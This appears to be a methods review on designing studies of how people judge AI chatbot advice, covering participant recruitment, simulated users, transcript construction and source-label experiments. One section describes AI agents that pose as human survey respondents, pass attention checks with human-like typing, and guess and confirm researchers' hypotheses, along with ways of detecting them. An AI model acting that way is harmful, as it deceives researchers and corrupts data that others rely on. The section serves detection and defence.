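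### Recruiting participants

Visser and colleagues excluded anyone who had been through a cancer consultation as a patient or relative. This made the students more alike and meant that none of them judged the surgeon from experience. They cite earlier research suggesting that such stand-ins can validly evaluate how a doctor communicates. Deciding whether to follow the doctor's advice is a different judgment, and people who have lived with an illness may know things about it that a vignette leaves out. In the Bangalore study, prior exposure to the illness made no significant difference to which bot people preferred, but with 100 participants in a phase, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference.

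A sensible compromise is to recruit both people who have the problem being studied and people who don't, and compare them. This is harder online, where participants have a financial reason to claim whatever problem a study requires, as Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, told Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). To make false claims harder, a researcher looking for people with back pain can ask about ten complaints at once without revealing which one qualifies.

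A convenience sample is a poor guide to what share of the public would accept some advice, but it can still give a fair estimate of how much an explanation changes acceptance. Having too many graduates in the sample biases that estimate only if the explanation affects graduates and non-graduates differently, so researchers should recruit enough people from each group to check.

Commercial panels, companies' pools of paid survey-takers, also vary in quality. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that run their own panels supplied better answers than marketplaces that buy respondents from many sources. They charged more, but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. This result favors Prolific, which runs its own panel, paid for the study and employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon.

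Some bad answers come from participants who have trouble reading the language. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* (2026) reports Leib Litman's finding that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad with little or no English, answering surveys for money. Participants who struggle with the text may respond to its length or to a familiar word, which makes a subtle difference between two replies hard to study. A comprehension question about the advice will catch many of them. Translation and recorded audio are better than exclusion for participants the researcher wants to include, since people who read with difficulty use chatbots too.

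### AI agents that answer surveys

Researchers can no longer safely assume that a coherent set of answers came from a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that gives a language model an invented age, income, education and home state, keeps a record of its earlier answers, and enters new ones with human-like typing and mouse movements. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also understood vignettes well enough to answer questions about them, and could work out what the researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

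Agents that can guess a study's hypothesis can create a false effect. If a share *c* of the answers comes from agents, the measured effect is (1 − *c*) times the human effect plus *c* times the agents' effect. Older bots clicked at random, so they had no effect of their own and only diluted the result. But if one answer in ten comes from an agent that guesses the hypothesis and shifts its ratings by two points to match, the study will find an effect of 0.2 points even if the human effect is zero.

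Researchers still disagree about how often AI agents answer online surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five that people rarely failed and AI agents often failed. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, between 9% and 20% on five other platforms, and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Gordon and colleagues found much lower rates, with agents making up 11–16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

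Part of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who paste in text or look up answers, while Gordon's main test was designed to detect automated software. That test correctly classified all 249 surveys in a trial, but Prolific hasn't released it to outside researchers, and Westwood told Retraction Watch that this means nobody can verify the results.

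Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey when someone gives it the link. Holding an account on a well-run panel for months without raising suspicion would be much harder. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is fair. Zhang and colleagues' experiment partly supports it. An expert who knew all their tests built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1.

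Participants who get some help from a chatbot are a more common problem than fully automated respondents. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report that 45% of participants copied or pasted on one page of a pilot study on Prolific. Not all of them were using AI, but many of the answers looked machine-written. In a study of AI advice, a participant might paste the transcript into a chatbot and ask whether the advice is good, and the researcher would then record the chatbot's answer as a human judgment.

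AI-generated survey responses are a particular problem for studies of AI advice, because people who hand a survey to AI are unlikely to have typical opinions of AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed tests for AI use and 1.04 among those who passed. On Mechanical Turk, removing the suspected AI responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people tested in person.

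The best single test in that study was the pattern of typing. Other studies used instructions in invisible text that only an agent would read, or questions that are easy for AI and too hard for nearly all people. Each measure has drawbacks. Rilla and colleagues note that blocking copy and paste would shut out participants who use language models only to translate the instructions. Supervised video calls are the most reliable check, but they take a lot of staff time. Researchers also need to try their tests on people they have met, because people can fail them too. Zhang and colleagues rejected some tests that more than 16% of their in-person participants failed.

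### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers use language models in place of human participants. They describe a person to the model, show it the vignette and record its answer, which costs almost nothing. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) from published experiments on media. A main effect is an overall difference between conditions. The simulated participants did much worse with interactions, where the size of an effect depends on something else, such as the reader's education, and reproduced only 6 of 22.

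Larger models are better at reproducing the results of experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments about business decisions. The largest version of Qwen reproduced seven, while a version about a tenth of its size failed on six. Today's models are stronger than any of these, so the success rates for main effects are probably out of date.

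When language models stand in for human participants, the size of an effect is harder to reproduce than its direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used an experiment in which people judged the accuracy of political headlines, with or without an AI system's opinion of each headline's credibility. Some models reproduced the human participants' effects in the same direction. Others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects, and models did not reliably reproduce how much the effects varied between groups. A developer could learn from such a simulation that an AI's opinion influences people, but not whether the influence is large enough to matter.

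*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that models' answers can also vary less than people's. Describing the person in more detail may not help much, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) finds that richer personas still fail to make a model answer as a particular individual would. In Bangalore, the average hid two groups with opposite preferences, and a model that stayed close to the average would have missed the most important result. It might also have got the average wrong, because *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions of 70 survey experiments were less accurate for under-represented groups.

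It is also hard to decide how much to tell a model about the experiment. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), a model that doesn't know what the researcher is varying may overlook it, while a model that does know may give it too much weight. Human participants can have the same problems, but a researcher can ask a few of them how they read the material. A model's account of its own reading is a less reliable guide to what people would notice.

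Simulated respondents are more useful for preparing a study than for replacing one. A researcher could ask a model what readers might assume about "a hospital's chatbot" and get a list of 20 possible inferences in a minute. The list will include some wrong inferences and miss some correct ones, but it is a good start for writing placebo questions, which human participants can then answer.

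## Writing, generating and checking the transcripts

Once researchers have chosen the situations and participants, they need a conversation to show. They can write one themselves, prompt a language model for the chatbot's replies and edit them, take a real exchange from a forum or chat log, or have a second language model play the user. The more of the text they control, the less certain they can be that it resembles what chatbots and users write.

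### Scripts, prompted replies and real exchanges

A script gives the most control, because two versions can differ in a single sentence, but it may reflect the researcher's idea of a chatbot. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2023), in *Creating and administering video vignettes for a study*, had a similar problem when they scripted films of a doctor explaining an uncertain diagnosis. They built the scripts from phrases that doctors had used in an earlier study. Their high-uncertainty versions combined phrases from several doctors, so they may express more doubt than any one doctor would. Researchers can also build scripts from real chatbot replies, but combining phrases from several replies carries the same risk of exaggeration.

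Prompting a chatbot produces realistic replies, but they may differ in more ways than the researcher asked for. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci (2026) instructed one version of GPT-5.2 to be warm and another to be neutral and task-focused, sent both the same messages, and lightly edited the replies. One message came from a user who had suicidal thoughts and didn't want to call anyone. The neutral reply told the user to contact a crisis service as soon as possible. The warm reply recommended emergency services or a crisis line only if the user might act on the thoughts. Branch and Covaci used these examples to discuss design and didn't test them on readers. In an experiment on warmth, readers might prefer the neutral reply because its advice was firmer, so the researcher would have to edit the replies until the advice matched.

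The prompt can also make the replies less typical. In the German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, researchers added to each patient's question a request that ChatGPT answer as if it were a physician. A patient who asked only the question might have got a different reply.

Real exchanges contain spelling mistakes, digressions and omissions that a scriptwriter wouldn't think of, but the researcher controls little except which exchanges to use. Private exchanges are hard to get. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compares simulated patients with actors playing patients, partly because privacy rules restrict access to real consultations. Forum posts are public, but a reader can often find the author by searching for a quoted sentence. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) therefore paraphrased patients' questions when they published *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence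 Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, though they gave the chatbot the original wording. Forum exchanges are also usually short. Of the 195 that Ayers and colleagues used, 182 had only one question and one physician's reply, so those 182 gave no evidence of how either adviser would handle a follow-up.

### Language models as users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person who wants help with a problem. It can produce hundreds of conversations cheaply, and unlike a script, it responds to whatever the chatbot writes. The researcher controls the user's character and what the user knows, but can't assume a real person would have written the same messages.

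Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this assumption for medical advice. They gave 1,298 UK adults scenarios written by doctors and asked what level of care each one called for and which conditions might explain it. Most participants consulted one of three chatbots. The researchers then repeated the exercise in 300 conversations with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for the people who used the same chatbots. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the people.

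Simulated patients and people found different scenarios difficult, so researchers cannot correct for the simulated patients' better performance by subtracting a constant. Where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing the level of care, people scored only about two to three points higher, and for naming conditions the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

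The conversations suggest why people did worse. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them and found that 16 opening messages left out information the chatbot needed. In nine of those 16, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer. People also missed good advice. Each chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of its conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. These participants were only playing patients, so people who are ill and frightened may differ from the simulations even more.

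A scripted user tends to volunteer the important facts, because the scriptwriter knows which ones matter. For example, a scripted user named Dana who asks whether to resign would probably mention in her first message that she has four months of savings. A real user in her position might write "i hate my job should i quit" and mention the savings only if the chatbot asked. Readers of the scripted transcript would then see better advice than many users get.

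Simulated users also write differently from people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks. The table compares GPT-4o with the people.

| Share of the customer's messages that | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| were short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| used polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
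| expressed uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| tried a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

The researchers identified these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. The differences still affected the outcome, as the customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In one small trial, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed. Some features improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

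People who are unhappy with a chatbot may argue with it or leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in a common test setup the prompt fixes the customer's willingness to go ahead, so the customer can't decide against it. Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers used less accusatory language than people did, but some newer models object too often and for the wrong reasons.

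*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' next messages in real ChatGPT conversations with what a simulated user wrote at the same point. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after the chatbot challenged their opinion and 8.2% of the time after it agreed. A GPT-6 model playing the user pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its objections depended much more on whether the chatbot was right. In one conversation, the chatbot agreed with a user who argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained what was wrong with it. Two Claude models were closer to real users in how much more they objected after a challenge than after agreement, but they objected far too often overall. Language models did all the labelling, so the exact rates are uncertain.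 Still, a transcript from such a simulation could easily show a chatbot debating an expert when the researcher wanted an ordinary user.

Results also depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the same shopping agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Simulated customers also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups of people than for others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for American speakers of Standard English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

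*SimulatorArena* (2025) offers some more encouraging evidence. It used 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, and gave simulated users profiles of real people's backgrounds and message styles. The simulated users' ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings. *MirrorBench* (2026) describes these tasks as narrow. They may also be easier to simulate than medical conversations, because a pupil can paste in the whole problem while a patient has to decide which symptoms to mention.

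Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one such model, UserLM, as more realistic than prompted models. But in Zhou and colleagues' tests, UserLM scored below most of the general models and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

In a transcript study, simulated users are therefore best used for drafting. A researcher who wants a realistic user could ask twenty people to play Dana with a working chatbot, then choose typical conversations to show the other participants. This takes a day or two longer than a simulation, but the transcripts will contain omissions and misunderstandings that people actually made.

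### When length and polish differ along with the source

Realistic replies from AI and humans usually differ in many ways at once, which creates a problem for studies that compare their advice. Ayers and colleagues took questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer patients, put each one to ChatGPT in December 2022, and removed telltale phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its replies. Three health professionals then judged each pair of replies without being told which was which. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated 45.1% of its replies as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

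The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Length, or the effort that usually goes with it, seems to explain some of the preference for the chatbot. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's replies 71.4% of the time against physicians' replies of more than median length, and 62.0% of the time against the longest quarter. Even then, the lengths were far from equal, since a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. The evaluators were also co-authors of the study, which could have influenced their judgments even though they didn't know who wrote each reply.

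*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with members of the public, who also rated the chatbot's replies higher. The researchers then coded the wording of the replies. The chatbot offered more validation, praised patients more for seeking help, gave more information, organised it better, and sounded less hurried. Any of these differences could have raised its ratings, and volunteers answering strangers for free had little reason to do most of these things.

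Longer replies don't always do better. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared advice about medicines from physicians and ChatGPT. The physicians outperformed ChatGPT, though their replies had a median of 77 words and ChatGPT's had a median of 186. Evaluators also identified ChatGPT's replies as AI in 209 of 210 judgments. Deleting a phrase or two therefore may not hide the source, and any opinions evaluators have about AI can still affect the ratings.

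More recently, *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used stronger human replies for comparison. The researchers took 50 posts from a forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, along with the comment readers had voted highest on each post and another highly rated one. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered the same posts. The raters were 161 people in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching and human resources. Each rated and ranked all four replies to two posts, without knowing the sources.

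Both models ranked above the top-voted comment, and their lead grew when raters considered the benefit over several months. Raters preferred the models' replies even though they marked them as AI far more often than the human ones. In the half of the posts for which Kumar and colleagues give word counts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top comments averaged 113. This gap is much smaller than in the physician study, but it is large enough that length could still have contributed to the preference.

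### Making the versions comparable

The simplest remedy is to match the length of the replies. *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (Nov, Singh and Mann, 2023) used a prompt that asked ChatGPT for about as many words as the human professional had written. Readers then can't prefer a reply just because it is longer, though they can still respond to its tone, layout or grammar. The chatbot also has to leave things out. A 52-word reply from ChatGPT would be fairer to the physicians in the Reddit study, but less like the replies patients get when they use ChatGPT.

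Another option is for one person to rewrite both replies. The writer lists the points each reply makes, then writes up both lists in the same style. This removes most differences in tone, layout and polish while keeping the differences in advice, but it also removes any real advantage of writing clearly or kindly. The writer may repair a weak argument without noticing, so a second person should compare the rewritten replies with the original lists. To measure content and style separately, the writer can produce four replies, with each adviser's points written once in the physician's style and once in the chatbot's.

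Minimal edits to a single reply are the best way to isolate one feature. The researcher changes only the words needed to create the intended difference. This works well for adding a warning or changing a recommendation, but less well for a feature like warmth, which affects the whole text.

Researchers need to check how minimal a language model's edits are. In their second study, Kumar and colleagues asked a model to improve 25 top-voted comments with small local changes that preserved the original voice, but the comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317. A different version of the prompt, which used suggestions from the earlier raters and limited the length, produced comments of 120 words. The 49 raters in this study ranked the long version best overall and the short one last, behind two edited versions of GPT-4o's advice. The model may have improved the advice, or the raters may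 have liked longer comments. The abstract describes the human advice as "unobtrusively polished", which is fair in that raters seldom recognised the edited comments as AI, but it understates edits that nearly tripled the comments' length.

Removing a difference in length between scripts is sometimes a mistake. Cox and colleagues left their high-uncertainty scripts longer because a doctor needs extra time to explain uncertainty. Their results therefore reflect the combined effect of the explanation and the time it takes, which is what a patient would experience. To isolate the effect of admitting doubt, a researcher would need to lengthen the other script with neutral material.

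### Checking the material before the study

The first check is expert review. Cox and colleagues sent their scripts to a gastroenterologist and a neurologist, who confirmed that the medical content was accurate and suggested small wording changes. In studies of AI advice, an expert should also confirm that the versions are equally correct, unless correctness is what the researcher is varying.

Next, people who don't know the hypothesis should read the material and report what they notice. Cox and colleagues asked 15 laypeople to rate how explicitly the doctor discussed uncertainty, from 0 to 10. The high-uncertainty scripts averaged about 8 and the others about 4 and 3, a clear difference. But each person read every version and answered a question that named the difference. Showing them every version was reasonable because participants in the main study also saw two. When each participant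 will see only one version, the test readers should see only one too. It also helps to ask an open question first, and then ask about features that shouldn't differ, such as friendliness.

Simulated conversations need the same kind of check. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three doctoral students rated how well 100 simulated dialogues matched the user profiles behind them, such as low health literacy or a strong belief in a rumour. The students could see the profiles while they rated. Guessing the profiles from the dialogues alone would have been a harder test, and closer to what participants in a transcript study have to do.

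Researchers can then ask people to rate how realistic the material is. Cox and colleagues first filmed a professional actor, but ten laypeople found him unnatural. They filmed again with a real doctor, and all ten preferred the new version without knowing he was a doctor. Another 14 people then rated how believable the doctor and the consultation were, and how well they could imagine being the patient. The average ratings were all above 8 out of 10. The published ratings are one per person, not one per version, so they don't show whether the two versions were equally believable. A researcher could test a transcript by mixing it with genuine ones and seeing whether regular chatbot users can pick it out.

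A pilot then tests the whole procedure, including the instructions and the screen. Bean and colleagues ran three pilots and, as a result, changed the scenarios from the third person to the second. Pilots this small can catch confusing instructions, but they can't show that two versions are the same in every other respect.

Finally, a study needs several transcripts per condition. With only one, readers may be responding to an odd phrase in that transcript instead of the feature the researcher varied. Suppose each reader judges one transcript, average ratings differ between transcripts of the same condition with standard deviation *τ*, and readers of the same transcript differ with standard deviation *σ*. With *m* transcripts and *n* readers per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

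√(2*τ*²/*m* + 2*σ*²/*n*).

Suppose ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.4 between transcripts (*τ*) and 1.5 between readers (*σ*). With one transcript and 500 readers per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is 0.574. Doubling the readers reduces it only to 0.570, but dividing the original 500 among eight transcripts per condition reduces it to 0.22. Creating both transcripts in each pair from the same original reduces it further, because an odd phrase in the original then appears in both conditions.

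Another reason to use several transcripts is that chatbots are inconsistent. Bean and colleagues found two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A researcher who had saved only one of those conversations would have made the chatbot look either excellent or dangerous to readers.

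### When the models change

Transcripts can become outdated as chatbots change. The chatbot replies in Ayers and colleagues' study came from GPT-3.5, which hardly anyone would now choose for medical questions. Comparisons of AI with human advice are the most likely to go out of date, because developers keep replacing their models. A finding about one feature of a text, such as whether giving a reason makes advice more acceptable, should last longer, though it may change as readers get used to chatbots.

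Readers don't necessarily rate newer models higher. Kumar and colleagues' raters scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on nearly every quality, although the two ranked about equally overall. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a 2026 study, assessors judged answers by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health questions from Reddit. Both models did better than physicians on nearly every measure, as GPT-3.5 had, but assessors more often disagreed that GPT-5 was empathetic. It is safer to attribute such results to the particular model than to "AI".

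Researchers can't always collect more replies from a model later. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic had retired it. Researchers should therefore save the complete, unedited replies, along with the model's exact version, the date, the settings and all the instructions. Others can then repeat the study with the same text, or put the same questions to a newer model and compare the replies.

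A model may have seen forum posts, and the human answers to them, in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with 20 posts from November 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o again beat the top comment, but the raters this time were three of the co-authors.

### Showing people harmful advice

Some readers of a transcript with harmful advice will have the same problem as the person in it, and they may remember the advice better than the correction. Researchers should use the mildest example that lets them answer their research question, and warn participants about distressing subjects before they agree to take part.

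Kumar and colleagues removed posts about self-harm and acute crises before anyone rated them. This protected the raters, but the study therefore didn't measure how AI advice compares in a crisis. A researcher who needs such material, like the suicidal user's message in Branch and Covaci's example, should let readers skip it and put the details of a crisis service on the same screen.

Researchers often have to conceal what they are testing until the end of the study. Cox and colleagues told participants that the study was about how doctors communicate, and explained their interest in uncertainty afterwards. If some of the advice was wrong, researchers should also repeat it in the debriefing, say plainly that it was wrong, explain why, and give the correct advice. They can then ask a short question to check that participants have understood.

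People who leave early miss a debriefing on the last page. In Bean and colleagues' study, 101 people dropped out after finishing the opening survey. Correcting each piece of advice immediately would reach more of these people, but it could make participants suspicious of everything they read next. Researchers can avoid most of both problems by showing the harmful transcript last, correcting it on the next screen, and having the survey company send the correction to anyone who leaves before seeing it.

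## How source labels and wording change the verdict

Readers can rate the same reply differently depending on who they think wrote it. A source label is what researchers tell participants about who wrote the advice, whether or not it is true. Blind comparisons, like those between physicians and ChatGPT, omit the label, but people who use a chatbot usually know what it is. Predicting how they will judge its advice therefore requires measuring the label's effect as well as the text's quality.

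### Crossing the true author with the stated author

Researchers can separate the two by collecting some replies from people and others from an AI system, and showing each reply under both labels. Suppose a careers adviser and a chatbot both answer Dana, who is wondering whether to resign. Half the readers of each reply learn that the adviser wrote it, and the other half that the chatbot did, so half of all readers see a false label. They rate how helpful the reply is from 1 to 7, with these averages:

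| | Labelled as the adviser's | Labelled as the chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser wrote it | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The chatbot wrote it | 5.6 | 4.8 |

Readers rate the chatbot's reply higher under either label, by 1.0 point in the first column and 0.6 in the second. The average of these, 0.8, is the effect of the text. The chatbot label lowers the rating of the adviser's reply by 0.4 and of the chatbot's reply by 0.8, so the average effect of the label is −0.6. The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, (4.8 − 5.6) − (4.2 − 4.6) = −0.4. The label lowers the rating of the chatbot's reply more, perhaps because that reply sympathised with Dana and readers find sympathy from a machine hollow.

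A study that uses only honest labels has two of these cells, 4.6 and 4.8. The difference of 0.2 is the text effect plus the label effect, 0.8 − 0.6, and the interaction cancels out. This is the right figure for a careers service that plans to replace its advisers with a chatbot and say so. But a slightly better text and a label with no effect could also produce 0.2, so a developer couldn't use the figure to decide whether to work on the writing or on the chatbot's reputation.

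Leaving out the labels doesn't isolate the effect of the text either, because readers guess who wrote each reply. Suppose they react to their guess as they would to a label. If they guess at random, the chatbot's reply averages 5.2 and the adviser's 4.4, a difference of 0.8, which is the full text effect. If 80% guess correctly, the averages are 4.96 and 4.52, and the difference falls to 0.44. If everyone guesses correctly, it is 0.2 again. So when AI replies are as easy to recognise as they were in the comparison of advice about medicines, an unlabelled study gives much the same result as an honestly labelled one.

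Asking readers who they think wrote a reply is useful, but those beliefs aren't randomly assigned. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians guessed who had written psychological advice about as well as chance, yet they gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. The belief may have raised the rating, or the clinicians may have assumed that good advice came from an expert. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, points out that label experiments can't settle this because, by design, they don't show how people form a belief when there is no label.

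### What the label experiments found

Yin, Jia and Wakslak used the crossed design in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants received a reply from a person or an AI, and the researchers told them, sometimes falsely, which it was. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, according to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. A study that used only accurate labels would therefore have missed both effects.

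Most label experiments use a simpler design, in which everybody reads the same text and only the label varies. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people short exchanges about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The label named a physician, an AI or a physician working with AI. In the first of their two studies, readers rated the physician's advice as more empathetic and more reliable than the AI's, but the standardised differences were small, at 0.27 and 0.28. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one with the physician label would give the higher rating about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Advice with the joint label was rated no better than advice with the AI label.

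In the second study, people were also less willing to follow advice with either AI label. At the end they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, and 19.3% did so after the physician label, 18.5% after the AI label and 22.9% after the joint label. None of the differences was significant, but with 410 people in each group the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the label could still have modestly affected people's interest in the service.

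The effect also appears when people judge replies to their own emotional situations. In the nine studies reported in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people received AI-written replies and found them more empathetic and supportive when they were labelled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and it held across different reply lengths, response delays and language models.

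Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether the description of an AI affects its credibility. They randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to read advice from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as not built for clinical use. Average credibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The two AI systems did not differ significantly, so describing the AI nurse as medically trained gave it no detectable advantage overall.

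The researchers also varied whether the advice matched common expectations. For example, one version told a man with chest discomfort to go to the emergency room, and the other suggested treating acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. Expected advice scored 0.34 points higher on credibility. Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message matters more than the source. Their results support this for ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, which were 0.28 points higher on a four-point scale when the advice matched expectations and about 0.15 points higher when it came from a human nurse. The message and the source had about equal effects on credibility.

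All three projects used text that an AI had written or drafted, so they tested only the bottom row of the table above. In that example, the chatbot label lowered the rating of the chatbot's reply twice as much as it lowered the rating of the adviser's. These experiments could not have detected such a difference. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested both human-written and AI-written text. Among 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, an AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether a human or an AI had written them.

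Some of the experiments also kept only the people who had noticed the label. In their second study, Reis and colleagues excluded 137 people who named the wrong source at the end. Landrum and colleagues immediately removed anyone who got the source wrong and deleted their data, so we can't tell how many people they removed or whether they removed more under one label than another. The remaining groups were similar in size (488, 487 and 527), which is mildly reassuring. Because the results from both teams describe people who know the source, they are a reasonable guide to how users judge a chatbot they opened themselves, but probably exaggerate the effect of a line of small print under an article.

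### Whether people mark AI down or humans up

If advice labelled "physician" scores higher than the same advice labelled "AI", readers may be marking the AI down or the physician up. Telling these apart requires a group that sees no label. Zhang and Gosline included one in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, a study of persuasive writing. Readers rated a text's quality higher when they knew a human expert had written it, but knowing that an AI was involved made no difference to their ratings.

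Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found a similar pattern in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They had GPT-4 answer 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column, in the columnist's style. One group of participants saw the columnist's and GPT-4's advice with accurate labels, and another saw the same pairs without labels. Participants chose GPT-4's advice as more useful 46.8% of the time with labels and 53.7% without. They also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7. Based on the published estimates, labels raised the columnist's average from about 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered GPT-4's from about 5.05 to 4.90. GPT-4's drop was not statistically significant, so most of the change may have come from the columnist's reputation.

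In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people read texts labelled as AI-written and 391 read the same texts with no source given. Trustworthiness ratings averaged 5.21 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (*P* = .061). The groups were even closer on interest, understanding and intention to act.

By contrast, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that mentioning AI made people less willing to make an appointment with a physician, even when the physician used it only for paperwork. The study showed 1,276 adults a portrayal of a physician that either didn't mention AI or said the physician used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness averaged 3.61 with no mention of AI, 3.32 with administrative AI, and 3.16 and 3.15 with the other two uses.

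These findings are compatible if we consider what people assume when they see no label. Someone reading about a physician assumes a human does all the work, so mentioning AI changes that assumption. Someone reading an anonymous text online may already suspect that an AI wrote it, so the label tells them little. An unlabelled group therefore reflects what participants believe at the time, and those beliefs will shift as AI-written text becomes more common. The study itself can also shift them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites evidence that distrust of AI-written text arises where people believe human and AI texts are mixed together. A participant who has just rated a reply labelled "AI" may be more suspicious of the next, unlabelled one.

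### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Well before chatbots were common, researchers disagreed about whether people prefer human or machine advice. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake abandon it more readily than they would a person. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, found that participants preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from people across a range of estimates and forecasts.

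The studies differed in several ways, including whether participants had watched the algorithm fail, but the descriptions of the advisers may be enough to reverse a result. In 2021, Hou and Jung produced algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in another by changing only how they described the human and the algorithm. The result depended on how expert each one sounded. Comparing "an algorithm" with "another participant" is very different from comparing it with "a specialist with 20 years of experience", though both could appear in an abstract as a comparison of human and machine.

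In Fu and Hanaki's (2024) *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, students received advice from ChatGPT, other students or linguists while estimating how much of a news article a human had written. They relied on both ChatGPT and linguists more than on other students, so they may simply have preferred whoever seemed to know more. Without the comparison between linguists and other students, the result would have looked like appreciation of AI.

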